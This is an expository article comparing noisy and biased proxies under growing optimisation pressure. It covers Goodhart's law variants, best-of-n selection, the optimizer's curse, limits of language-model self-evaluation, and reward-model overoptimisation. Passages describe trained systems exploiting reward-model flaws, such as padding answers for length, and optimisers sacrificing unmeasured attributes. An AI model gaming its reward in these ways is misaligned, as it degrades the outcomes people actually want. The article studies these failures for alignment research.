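# Noisy and biased proxies: which is safer as optimisation grows stronger

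## Goals, proxies and the two kinds of error

A proxy is a quantity that people measure when the thing they want is impossible or too expensive to measure. Exam marks stand in for learning, and the score from a trained model stands in for a person's opinion of a chatbot's answer. All proxies have errors. How much the errors matter depends on their kind and on how strongly someone optimises for the proxy. A proxy that works well under weak optimisation can be the worse choice when optimisation is strong.

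A prize committee needs to pick one winning essay and can hire one of two examiners. The careful examiner reads closely and judges arguments well, but she unknowingly adds marks for length, without limit. The hasty examiner favours no type of essay, but his marks out of 100 can easily be ten points too high or too low. Which examiner should the committee hire if it has 5 essays to choose from, and which if it has 5,000?

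Five essays will probably all be of ordinary length, so the careful examiner's extra marks for length will hardly differ between them. She will usually pick the best essay or something near it, while the hasty examiner will often miss it. A pile of 5,000 is likely to contain a few enormous essays, and a rambling one may come first because of its extra marks for length. The hasty examiner's winner from that pile will be both good and lucky, so it will not be as good as its mark suggests, but it will still be good. In this story the committee should switch from the careful examiner to the hasty one as the pile grows, but that depends on details such as how large the careful examiner's bonus can get. If it could never exceed two or three marks, she would most likely remain the better choice for the 5,000 as well.

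### Two components of error

Write V for the goal, the quantity one wants more of (here, the worth of an essay), and U for the proxy, the measured quantity by which someone chooses among options or trains a system. An option also has other properties, such as length or topic, which we can bundle together as x. The proxy then splits into three parts:

U = V + b(x) + e

The term e is random error, meaning that once we know an option's goal value, none of its properties helps to predict e. The term b(x) is systematic error, also called structural error. It depends on some property of the option, so it recurs wherever that property occurs. Here, a "noisy proxy" has large random error and no systematic error, like the hasty examiner. A "biased proxy" has little random error and some systematic error, like the careful examiner.

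Here, a proxy is "unbiased" only if its error averages to zero within every group of options that share some property, which is a stricter requirement than the word often carries. Suppose that half the essays are long, and that an examiner gives long essays 4 marks too many and short essays 4 too few. Her errors average to zero over the whole pile, but she is still biased in this sense because they don't average to zero among the long essays or among the short ones. As a result, too many long essays will reach the top of her ranking, which is where the winner comes from.

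An overall accuracy figure does not separate bias from noise. If the random part of this examiner's error has a standard deviation of 2 marks, her mean squared error is 20, with 16 from bias and 4 from noise. The hasty examiner, with a standard deviation of 10, has a mean squared error of 100. By that measure she is five times as accurate, but the figure does not show where in the pile her errors are.

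Random error can be redrawn or frozen. It is redrawn if the hasty examiner gives the same essay a new mark, with a new error, each time the committee asks him to mark it. The average of k such marks has 1/k of the error variance of a single mark. The error is frozen if he writes down his first mark and reads it back whenever anyone asks. Chance still produced the error, but it is now fixed for that essay, so asking again only repeats it.

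Proxies in machine learning usually have frozen error. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, and once training ends it gives the same answer the same score every time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a setup with no noise in the labels. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the human judges, and the answer it scored higher was always labelled as the preferred one. Smaller models trained on 100,000 of these comparisons, less a tenth held back for testing, still made errors because they were small and had seen limited data. Such errors are partly due to chance, since a second training run would have produced somewhat different ones, but they are fixed within any one trained model. They also tend to be alike for similar texts, so some of a learned model's frozen error behaves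 as systematic error.

The distinction makes no difference when a marker goes through a fixed pile of essays once, since each essay gets one mark either way. But frozen error can become the more dangerous kind when a search can return to the same options, or when a system trains against the score for long enough to learn where the errors are.

### How to measure the strength of optimisation

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n, which draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Here n measures the strength of optimisation, as does the fraction kept when a selector accepts everything above a cut-off. To put these on one scale, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen options has moved from the starting distribution. If an option y had probability p(y) at the start and has q(y) after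 optimisation, the divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over options drawn from q. It is zero if the distribution hasn't changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

If a cut-off keeps the top fraction f and we choose among the survivors at random, each survivor is 1/f times as likely to be chosen as before, so the KL divergence is ln(1/f). OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this case to explain why KL divergence measures how much optimisation someone has done.

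Best-of-n takes one more step. Describe each candidate by its quantile u on the proxy score, with u = 1 at the top. Before selection u is uniform between 0 and 1. All n candidates fall below a given u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the winner's average value of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average works out at −1/n, and the result is the standard formula:

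KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For large n the second term is close to 1, so best-of-n moves the distribution about as far as keeping the top 2.7/n of the pool would. Some values:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Fraction kept that gives the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 5,000 | 7.52 | 0.054% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% |

The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though papers often state it as an exact equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as more samples are drawn. The formula overshoots because the same output can be drawn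 more than once. If no single output has a probability above δ, the overshoot is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This is usually negligible for long texts. For example, if δ is one in a billion and n is 5,000, the overshoot is at most 0.05 nats.

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so strong optimisation by best-of-n takes a very large number of samples. Developers who want more optimisation use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step towards outputs that score well. The number of training steps is then another measure of optimisation strength. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same divergence.

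Gao and colleagues conclude, however, that KL divergence is a sound measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and that without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A model can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without adding optimisation.

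### Selecting and intervening

All the measures above except training steps assume a pool of options that exists before anyone chooses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model selection this way, with a decision-maker who sets a threshold and admits every state of the world in which the metric reaches it. Intervening changes the options themselves, or the process that produces them. For example, a committee that picks from a finished pile of essays is selecting, but if a school first tells its pupils what the examiner rewards, it is intervening. The pupils may start to pad their essays, and the committee would then receive very long essays that would not otherwise have been written.

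The essay *Selection vs Control* makes a related distinction. A selection process, such as a search algorithm, can try many options and get feedback on each before it outputs a single choice, and only that final choice matters. A control process, such as a guided missile, gets one path through the world, and each decision affects the choices that come after it. One common measure of optimisation power is how small a target a process hits out of all the possibilities, which is the same as the fraction kept. This can be counted when there is an explicit pool of options, but a controller takes only one path, so anyone who wants to measure its power must first settle what would have happened otherwise. Reinforcement learning has features of both, since it tries many outputs during training but also changes the system that produces the next outputs.

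### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Scott Garrabrant argued in a December 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms, and his 2018 paper with David Manheim refined them.

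In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for the proxy also selects for its random error, so the chosen option is worse than its score suggests. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but a random seven-footer is unlikely to be as good as the league's best player, who may well be shorter.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection reaches proxy values so extreme that the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. An anemometer may read correctly in ordinary weather but too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change of regime and distinguish it from model insufficiency, in which a simple relation was only ever approximate. For instance, a straight line fitted to moderate values leaves out terms that are small in that range but large at the extremes.

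*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. A teacher who alters grades, for example, raises the metric without improving what pupils have learned. Besides this direct manipulation, the 2018 paper describes intervening on an intermediate link between goal and metric, and intervening on a cause that the two share. Drilling pupils in test technique, for example, acts on a shared cause and can raise scores on two different tests while weakening the connection between them.

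In *adversarial Goodhart*, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. In colonial India, for example, people supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional Goodhart, the first entry on the list, is not Goodhart's law at all. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse a measure at the top, so the relationship has not collapsed. Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of the effects, because no inexact metric can avoid it. The dispute is partly about terminology, but the objection matters for comparing proxies because, under well-behaved random error, a higher score still means a better option on average. Selecting harder then yields less than the scores suggest, but it does not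 make the expected outcome worse. On the related question of randomness in the goal itself, Mateusz argues in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* that misjudging noise that simply adds to the outcome is a mild mistake, because the best action stays the same.

Random error therefore corresponds to the regressional mechanism, and systematic error to the extremal and causal ones, though the second match is looser. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a metric that depends on something besides the goal, as the careful examiner's marks depend on length. If that second factor varies as ordinary error typically does, it adds to the noise. Suppose that essay lengths follow a bell curve unrelated to quality and that every extra page earns the same bonus. Choosing one essay by her marks is then no different from choosing by marks with random error of the same spread.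 Her bias becomes a different sort of problem when a few essays are far longer than the bell curve would predict, when the bonus rises faster than the page count, or when pupils learn to pad.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that random error causes more loss than structural error when selection is weak, and less when selection is strong. If this is right, a precise but biased proxy should give better results than a noisy but unbiased one at first, but worse results once selection is strong enough.

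It holds only under certain conditions, the most important of which concern rare, large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimisation depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Long tails make it more likely that optimising the proxy damages the goal. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, report that ignoring causal structure when learning in a setting that has it can itself make the proxy and the goal diverge.

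The condition on tails applies to noise as much as to bias. Suppose the hasty examiner accidentally writes down 100 for about one essay in a thousand, and 0 about as often. Nobody would notice in a pile of five, but in a pile of 5,000 about five essays will get full marks by mistake, and one of them will very probably win the prize.

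## What random error costs as selection grows stronger

Suppose the committee hires the hasty examiner and keeps enlarging the pile. His winner comes first partly on merit and partly by luck. The usual way to work out how much each contributes is to assume that goal values and errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves), which gives a short formula.

### Best-of-n with a noisy proxy

Suppose a candidate's proxy score is U = V + e, where the goal value V and the error e are normal and independent. V is measured from the pool's average, so a random candidate has an expected goal value of zero. The standard deviations of V, e and U are σ_V, σ_e and σ_U. Variances of independent quantities add, so σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_e². The correlation between proxy and goal is then ρ = σ_V/σ_U, which equals 1 for a perfect proxy and approaches 0 as the noise grows.

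Let m_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The integral for it, which *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) sets out in a more general form, is

m_n = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the density of that distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Numerically, m_n is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The scores have standard deviation σ_U, so the winner's expected score is σ_U·m_n.

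Only part of that score is merit. Among candidates with a given score u, the average goal value is

E[V | U = u] = u·σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_e²) = ρ²·u

so goal and noise share the credit for a high score in proportion to their variances. The same holds for the winner, because beating the other candidates tells us nothing about its goal value that its score has not already told us. Multiplying the winner's expected score by ρ², and using σ_U = σ_V/ρ, gives

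expected goal value of the winner = ρ·σ_V·m_n

Gao and colleagues use the same split in proportion to the variances to describe regressional Goodhart. They prove that it also holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within narrow limits.

Suppose σ_V = 1 and the noise has variance 3. The scores then have variance 4, and ρ = 0.5. If the committee averages four independent marks for each essay, the noise variance falls to 0.75 and ρ rises to 0.756. The table gives expected values for the winner, in standard deviations of the goal.

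| n | Goal value, perfect proxy | Goal value, one measurement | Goal value, average of four | Winner's score, one measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.90 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.45 | 6.48 |

The goal value never falls as n grows, because m_n always rises and ρ is positive. The improvement slows, though. With one measurement, going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.48, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.37. An individual choice can still be worse than the pool's average, which happens about one time in five for the winner of 10 and about one time in thirty for the winner of 1,000.

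This kind of noise therefore cannot explain a goal value that rises and then falls. When Gao and colleagues saw such a peak in their experiments with reward models, they concluded that either the noise had a different shape or another kind of error was present.

The loss from noise, compared with a perfect proxy, is (1 − ρ)·σ_V·m_n. This is a constant share of the perfect proxy's gain at every n, equal to half with one measurement and about 24% with the average of four. The absolute loss grows with n, from 0.77 at n = 10 to 1.62 at n = 1,000 with one measurement. So a biased proxy can fall behind a noisy one under strong selection only if the loss from bias grows faster than the loss from noise.

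### Why two normal proxies never change places

If two proxies are each jointly normal with the same goal, their winners have expected goal values ρ₁·σ_V·m_n and ρ₂·σ_V·m_n. (Two quantities are jointly normal if every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve.) The factor m_n is the same in both, so the proxy with the higher correlation gives the higher expected goal value at every n from 2 upwards, and its lead widens as n grows. In the table, the average of four measurements leads the single measurement by 0.39 at n = 10, 0.64 at n = 100 and 0.83 at n = 1,000.

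The result also applies to the careful examiner if her bonus for length is normally distributed and unrelated to the essays' worth, because the bonus then acts like noise. Suppose the essays' worth has a standard deviation of 1, her bonus 0.5 and her random error 0.2. Her marks then have variance 1 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 1.29, and their correlation with worth is 0.88. If the hasty examiner's correlation is 0.5, her winner from a pile of 5,000 is worth 3.24 on average and his is worth 1.84. Under these assumptions, the committee should keep her however large the pile becomes.

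The formula still holds if length is correlated with quality, provided that the two are jointly normal. The correlation changes only ρ. If longer essays tend to be better, her bonus does less harm, or even helps. If they tend to be worse, ρ is lower and can fall below zero. For example, if the essays' worth has a standard deviation of 1, the bonus has a standard deviation of 2, and length and worth have a correlation of −0.6, then the covariance between her marks and the goal is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Choosing by her marks would then do harm even with only two essays in the pile. So under the normal model a proxy can help or harm, but it can't help at first and harm later as selection grows stronger.

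Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. Their example is answer length, which might correlate with quality only because informative answers are both longer and better. If a reward model learned to credit length itself, selection would favour longer answers that were no better.

The formula leaves out that systematic error can be easier to detect and correct than noise. The careful examiner's winners will tend to be long, so someone who looks at a batch of them could notice the pattern and subtract the bonus for length. The hasty examiner's errors are random, so that examiner's winners would show no such pattern to correct.

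The ranking of two proxies can therefore change only if something alters the pool, as padding would, or breaks joint normality, as a few enormous essays or noise with much fatter tails would.

### The winner's curse

With one measurement, the winner of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 6.48 and an expected goal value of 1.62. Three quarters of the expected score is luck, although the scores are unbiased before selection. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this inflation and related it to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders must each estimate the value of something worth the same to all of them, such as an oil field, the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated it most.

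*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, which equals m_10.

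The inflation shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the truly best one then wins more often and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but an error made the inflation look too small, and they replaced the numbers in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007). At Δ = 1, where the best option wins 73% of the time, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. At Δ = 3, where the best option wins 98% of the time, it is still 0.07. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still print the old values.

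None of this depends on the bell curve, as a short proof by Ben-Haim shows. The option with the highest estimate is worth no more than the truly best option, and its estimate is at least as high as the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore never smaller than the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

Errors that all options share do not add to the overestimate that selection causes. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and selection picks it. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high only half the time, and the winner's estimate is right on average. Similarly, an examiner who adds ten marks to every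 essay misstates every score but does not change the ranking.

In the normal model, the curse inflates the forecast for the chosen option but doesn't change which option to choose. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of such options and ranks the options by the resulting averages. Here that means multiplying every score by ρ². If the examiner measures all options equally well, each score shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same and the top scorer is still the best bet.

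The shrunken figure matters when the winner is compared with something outside the pool. Suppose the committee could instead give the prize to an essay from last year that is known to be worth 2. This year's winner, chosen from 1,000 essays, has a score of about 6.5 and seems far better, but its expected worth is only 1.6, so last year's essay is the better choice.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that when some options have been measured more accurately than others, shrinkage can also move a lower but more accurate score above the top one. For example, suppose one essay scores 3 on a single measurement with noise variance 3, and another averages 1.5 over four such measurements. The first score shrinks to a quarter, or 0.75, while the second shrinks by a factor of 1/1.75, to 0.86, so the second essay is the better choice. Ranking by raw score tends to favour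 the options that were measured least accurately.

### What repeated measurement removes

In the worked case, averaging k marks with independent errors gives ρ = 1/√(1 + 3/k). This is 0.5 with one mark, 0.756 with four and 0.918 with sixteen, and it approaches 1 as k increases.

Measurements usually take time or money, so a committee has to choose between marking more essays and marking each essay more times. With 40 measurements, it could mark 40 essays once, for an expected goal value of 1.08, or 20 essays twice, for 1.18. Marking 10 essays four times gives 1.16, and marking 4 essays ten times gives only 0.90. Repetition becomes more valuable as the number of measurements grows, because m_n rises so slowly with n. Marking 100 essays four times takes 400 measurements and gives 1.90. The committee would need about 8,000 essays to reach the same value by marking each one once.

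Averaging marks reduces only the error that is redrawn with each mark. Suppose that 1 of the 3 units of noise variance in the worked case is frozen or comes from a rule such as the bonus for length. Averaging four marks then leaves an error variance of 1 + 2/4 = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.63. No number of marks can raise the correlation above 0.71. With 1,000 candidates, the expected goal value rises from 1.62 with one mark to 2.05 with four, and it can't exceed 2.29. A perfect proxy would give 3.24.

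### How much error remains when a language model grades itself

Language models now do much of the marking that this arithmetic applies to. A developer can have a model write many answers to one problem, ask the same model to rate them, and keep the one it rates highest. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same answer can get different ratings, and averaging several ratings of each answer should help.

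*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) measures how far extra compute helps models evaluate their own answers. Two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each wrote 128 answers per problem to problems from the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, 131 coding questions from LiveCodeBench, and 100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym. In the proposed method, SCORPIO, the model rates answers in random groups of four that change every round, and the answer with the highest average rating is selected.

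To study the errors, they took every pair of one wrong and one correct answer to a problem and asked how often the wrong answer's average rating was at least as high as the correct one's. Call this probability p. They estimated it by repeating the entire rating procedure 20 times, and then split it in two:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

They call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance of the ordering, where p is the probability that a pair comes out in the wrong order. A pair that comes out wrong nine times in ten contributes 0.81 of squared bias and 0.09 of variance. A pair that comes out wrong one time in ten contributes the same variance but only 0.01 of squared bias. Averaged over all pairs, the two parts add up to the expected ranking error.

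More rounds of rating steadily reduced the variance, which fell by 19% to 28% between 10 and 20 rounds, depending on the model and the tasks. The squared bias fell at first and then levelled off, changing by at most 8% over the same range. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. The researchers fitted the curve a + b/√M to the variance, where M is the number of rounds. They estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the error as M grows, based on the limit of that curve and the squared bias at 20 rounds. The curve fits well, but this higher range is an extrapolation beyond the rounds they ran.

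Buvanesh and colleagues explain that averaging reduces bias because their squared bias includes pairs in which the correct answer has the higher average rating but sometimes loses when single ratings fluctuate. More rounds settle those pairs in the right order, which removes their contribution to both parts of the error. The plateau consists of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher average rating. More rounds settle these in the wrong order, so a pair that used to go wrong 70% of the time then goes wrong almost always.

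Their "bias" is therefore a little different from the b(x) of a biased proxy. It covers every error that persists across repetitions, whether it follows from a property of the answers or is a chance error fixed in the model's weights. The experiment shows that most of the remaining error repeats, but not how much of that error would act like ordinary noise in a single pass through a fixed pool.

Because of the remaining error, the answer with the highest average rating was sometimes wrong when at least one of the 128 answers was correct. This gap in accuracy averaged 14.3 percentage points over the six combinations of model and task set. With an earlier method of self-rating, the gap grew as the number of answers increased. A normal noisy proxy also loses more in absolute terms as n rises, so a widening gap is not by itself evidence of bias. The plateau is better evidence, because further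 rounds would have removed noise that is redrawn each time. The researchers found the same pattern in a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 set of computer tasks. With eight attempts per task, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved.

Changing how the model measures can remove error that repeating the measurement does not. One mathematics problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The correct answer was 1/576, but 67 of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions gave 576, and only 45 were right. One wrong solution assumed without justification that all three numbers were greater than 1. When the model rated this solution alone, it gave it 10, the same mark it gave correct work, in 19 of 20 ratings. When it rated the solution in random groups of four, it gave it 1 or 2 in 17 of 20. In one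 such group, it compared the two final answers and found that nothing in the problem ruled out numbers below 1.

Using a different judge can help as well. When GPT-OSS-20B rated Qwen3.5-4B's answers, the ranking error after 20 rounds fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on the mathematics problems and from 0.23 to 0.13 on the coding questions. The chosen answer was correct on 71.6% of the coding questions, up from 57.0%. GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model, which could explain much of this, but judges of similar quality also make different mistakes. On the coding questions, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B had almost the same squared bias (0.17 and 0.18) but disagreed about 13.9% of the pairs. Averaging the two judges could therefore cancel some errors that more rounds with either one would repeat.

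## How structural error stays hidden under weak selection

Under the normal model, the careful examiner's bonus for length acts like noise. As long as her marks correlate positively with worth, choosing from a larger pile never lowers the average worth of her winner. But it can if her marks follow worth closely among ordinary essays and not among the few that score highest. Small piles rarely contain such high-scoring essays, so a committee that tried her out on small piles would find little wrong.

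### A relation simplified from ordinary data

People usually learn how a proxy relates to a goal from unselected options. A simple rule can fit those options well and still be wrong for more extreme ones.

Suppose longer essays are better up to a point, because they have room for more argument, and worse after that. Let x be an essay's length, measured in standard deviations from the average and normally distributed, and let its worth be V = x − 0.2x². Worth peaks at x = 2.5, a length that fewer than one essay in 150 exceeds. A committee that looked at fifty ordinary essays would see that longer ones are better, and might use length as the proxy. Over the whole pile, length and worth have a correlation of 0.96. But the longest of 100 essays is close to the best length, and in larger piles the longest essay is usually too long.

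Gao and colleagues describe the same error in a reward model. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the model may learn that length is good without limit. They had seen trained systems write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

### A change of regime

In the example above, a single formula holds for every essay, so a careful analyst could in principle detect the curve in ordinary data. The analyst couldn't do this if the relation changed beyond some proxy value. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, whose relation changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone could learn the relation near the ground perfectly and still be wrong higher up.

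In a simple model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to a threshold, and the proxy plus a different constant above it. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the goal equals the score up to 3 but is 4 lower than the score above that. Only about one option in 740 scores above 3. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates is above the threshold 1.3% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is above it 74% of the time. The winner's average goal value therefore falls sharply between 100 and 10,000 candidates. It then rises again, because nearly every winner is already above the threshold, where the goal still increases with the score.

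### A limit on what is possible

A proxy can also fail because no option is excellent on both the proxy and the goal. Garrabrant's 2017 post illustrates this with a proxy and goal that follow a correlated normal distribution, restricted to points inside a large circle around the origin.

Suppose U and V each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 before the cut, and the circle has radius 3. The cut removes fewer than 3% of the points. Every remaining option satisfies U² + V² ≤ 9, so the goal value at score u is at most √(9 − u²). At a score of 1, this ceiling is 2.83, so far above the average goal value of 0.80 that it hardly matters. At a score of 2, the ceiling is 2.24 and the average is 1.44. At 2.9, the ceiling is 0.77 and the average is 0.58, and at exactly 3 the only possible goal value is zero.

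Best-of-n raises the goal value at first, because higher scores go with higher goal values in the middle of the disk. As n grows, the winner's score approaches the maximum of 3, and the winner's goal value falls back towards zero, the pool average.

The table gives the winner's expected goal value in all three examples.

| n | Length as proxy | Regime change at 3 | Disk of radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
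| 1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Correlation in the whole pool | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The proxy with the highest correlation has the steepest fall. Correlation is an average over the whole pool, and the options that cause the fall are too rare to affect it much.

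### How often best-of-n reaches a rare bad region

Suppose a bad region holds a share δ of all options, and everything in it outscores everything outside it. Best-of-n then picks a bad option whenever at least one of the n candidates is bad, which has probability

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

If δ is 1 in 10,000, this is 0.1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 1,000 and 63% for n = 10,000.

The same formula applies to testing. A random sample of 1,000 options contains no bad option about nine times in ten. A tester would need about 30,000 options to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. The tester can save work by scoring all 30,000 with the proxy and having people judge only the highest scorers, since any bad options will be among them.

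A proxy's error in a rare region can outweigh a large gain elsewhere. Suppose the proxy equals the goal for 9,999 options in 10,000, whose values follow a standard normal distribution. The remaining option has a proxy score of 6 but a goal value of −10. The correlation between proxy and goal is still 0.99. If we choose the option with the highest proxy score from n random options, its expected goal value is 1.53 for n = 10, 2.38 for n = 100, 1.98 for n = 1,000 and −4.90 for n = 10,000.

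If the bad region is less rare, the peak comes much earlier. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are ordinary outputs, each with a probability of 49%, and their acceptabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but it triggers a spurious part of the reward. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the proxy ranks the two ordinary outputs correctly but puts the worst output first. Under best-of-n, the expected acceptability would rise from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four or five, then fall to 0.58 with fifty. It approaches 0.4 as n grows.

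Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general bound that doesn't require every bad option to have the same goal value. They use the calibration curve Q(u), which is the average goal value of options at quantile u of the proxy score, with u = 1 at the top. The winner's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected goal value under best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1

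This identity comes from earlier work, as Gui and colleagues acknowledge. It implies that two proxies with the same calibration curve give the same result at every n. If the curves differ only in the top share δ, the results can differ only when the winner comes from that share. The difference between them is therefore at most

(highest goal value − lowest goal value) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

which is never more than nδ times the range of the goal. If essays are worth between 0 and 100 marks and δ is 1 in 10,000, even the worst possible change in the top share alters the expected result by at most 0.1 marks for n = 10. For n = 1,000 the limit is 9.5 marks, and for n = 10,000 it is 63.

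In trials with small n, a proxy that gives its highest scores to disastrous candidates can look the same as one that gives them to the best candidates. Gui and colleagues also show that no finite pool can rule out a later fall in the goal value. If it is still rising with 1,000 candidates, it could fall with 100,000. Someone who plans to use a proxy at n = 100,000 therefore needs either evidence about roughly the top 1 in 100,000 of its scores or a reason to believe that the proxy's relation to the goal holds there.

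The bound applies to random draws from a fixed pool. An optimiser that changes its options in response to their scores can reach a rare region much sooner, and a system in training can learn to produce the errors.

### A proxy that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled an optimiser that keeps changing the world to raise its proxy, instead of sampling. A state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The proxy includes only J of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. It measures those J without error, so its only flaw is that it leaves out the others.

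The attributes compete for shared resources. A state is possible only if a cost function C(s), which rises with every attribute, is at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The optimiser may take any path through possible states, as long as it eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go.

If the optimiser settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy must be at its lowest value there. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

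That alone may not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The main theorem shows that, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility down to that level or below if two conditions hold. First, the set of possible states with at least that much utility must be compact, which here means, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, the lowest value of some omitted attribute must be low enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the first condition holds. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resources spent on it adds less utility, while the attributes that lose those resources become scarcer and more valuable.

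Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, so utility is 18.8. Moving resources to the two measured attributes raises utility until all four equal 5, where it reaches 20, and lowers it after that. The proxy is highest when the measured attributes are 7.07 each and the others are zero, which gives a utility of 14.1.

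In this example the loss is limited. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but with a sum of squares this is true only while the attribute is above zero. Pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no resources, so the optimiser doesn't do it, and utility stops falling at 14.1. An unlimited loss therefore depends on this assumption about the world as well as on the omission. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recorded reviewers' doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and how transparent the conditions are.

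The model also includes two remedies. The optimiser could keep every omitted attribute constant, so that a suitable proxy agrees exactly with utility. This is hard to arrange for attributes that nobody has listed. Or the person could replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most in the current state. This guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes nothing and the world changes little between updates. If the optimiser may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

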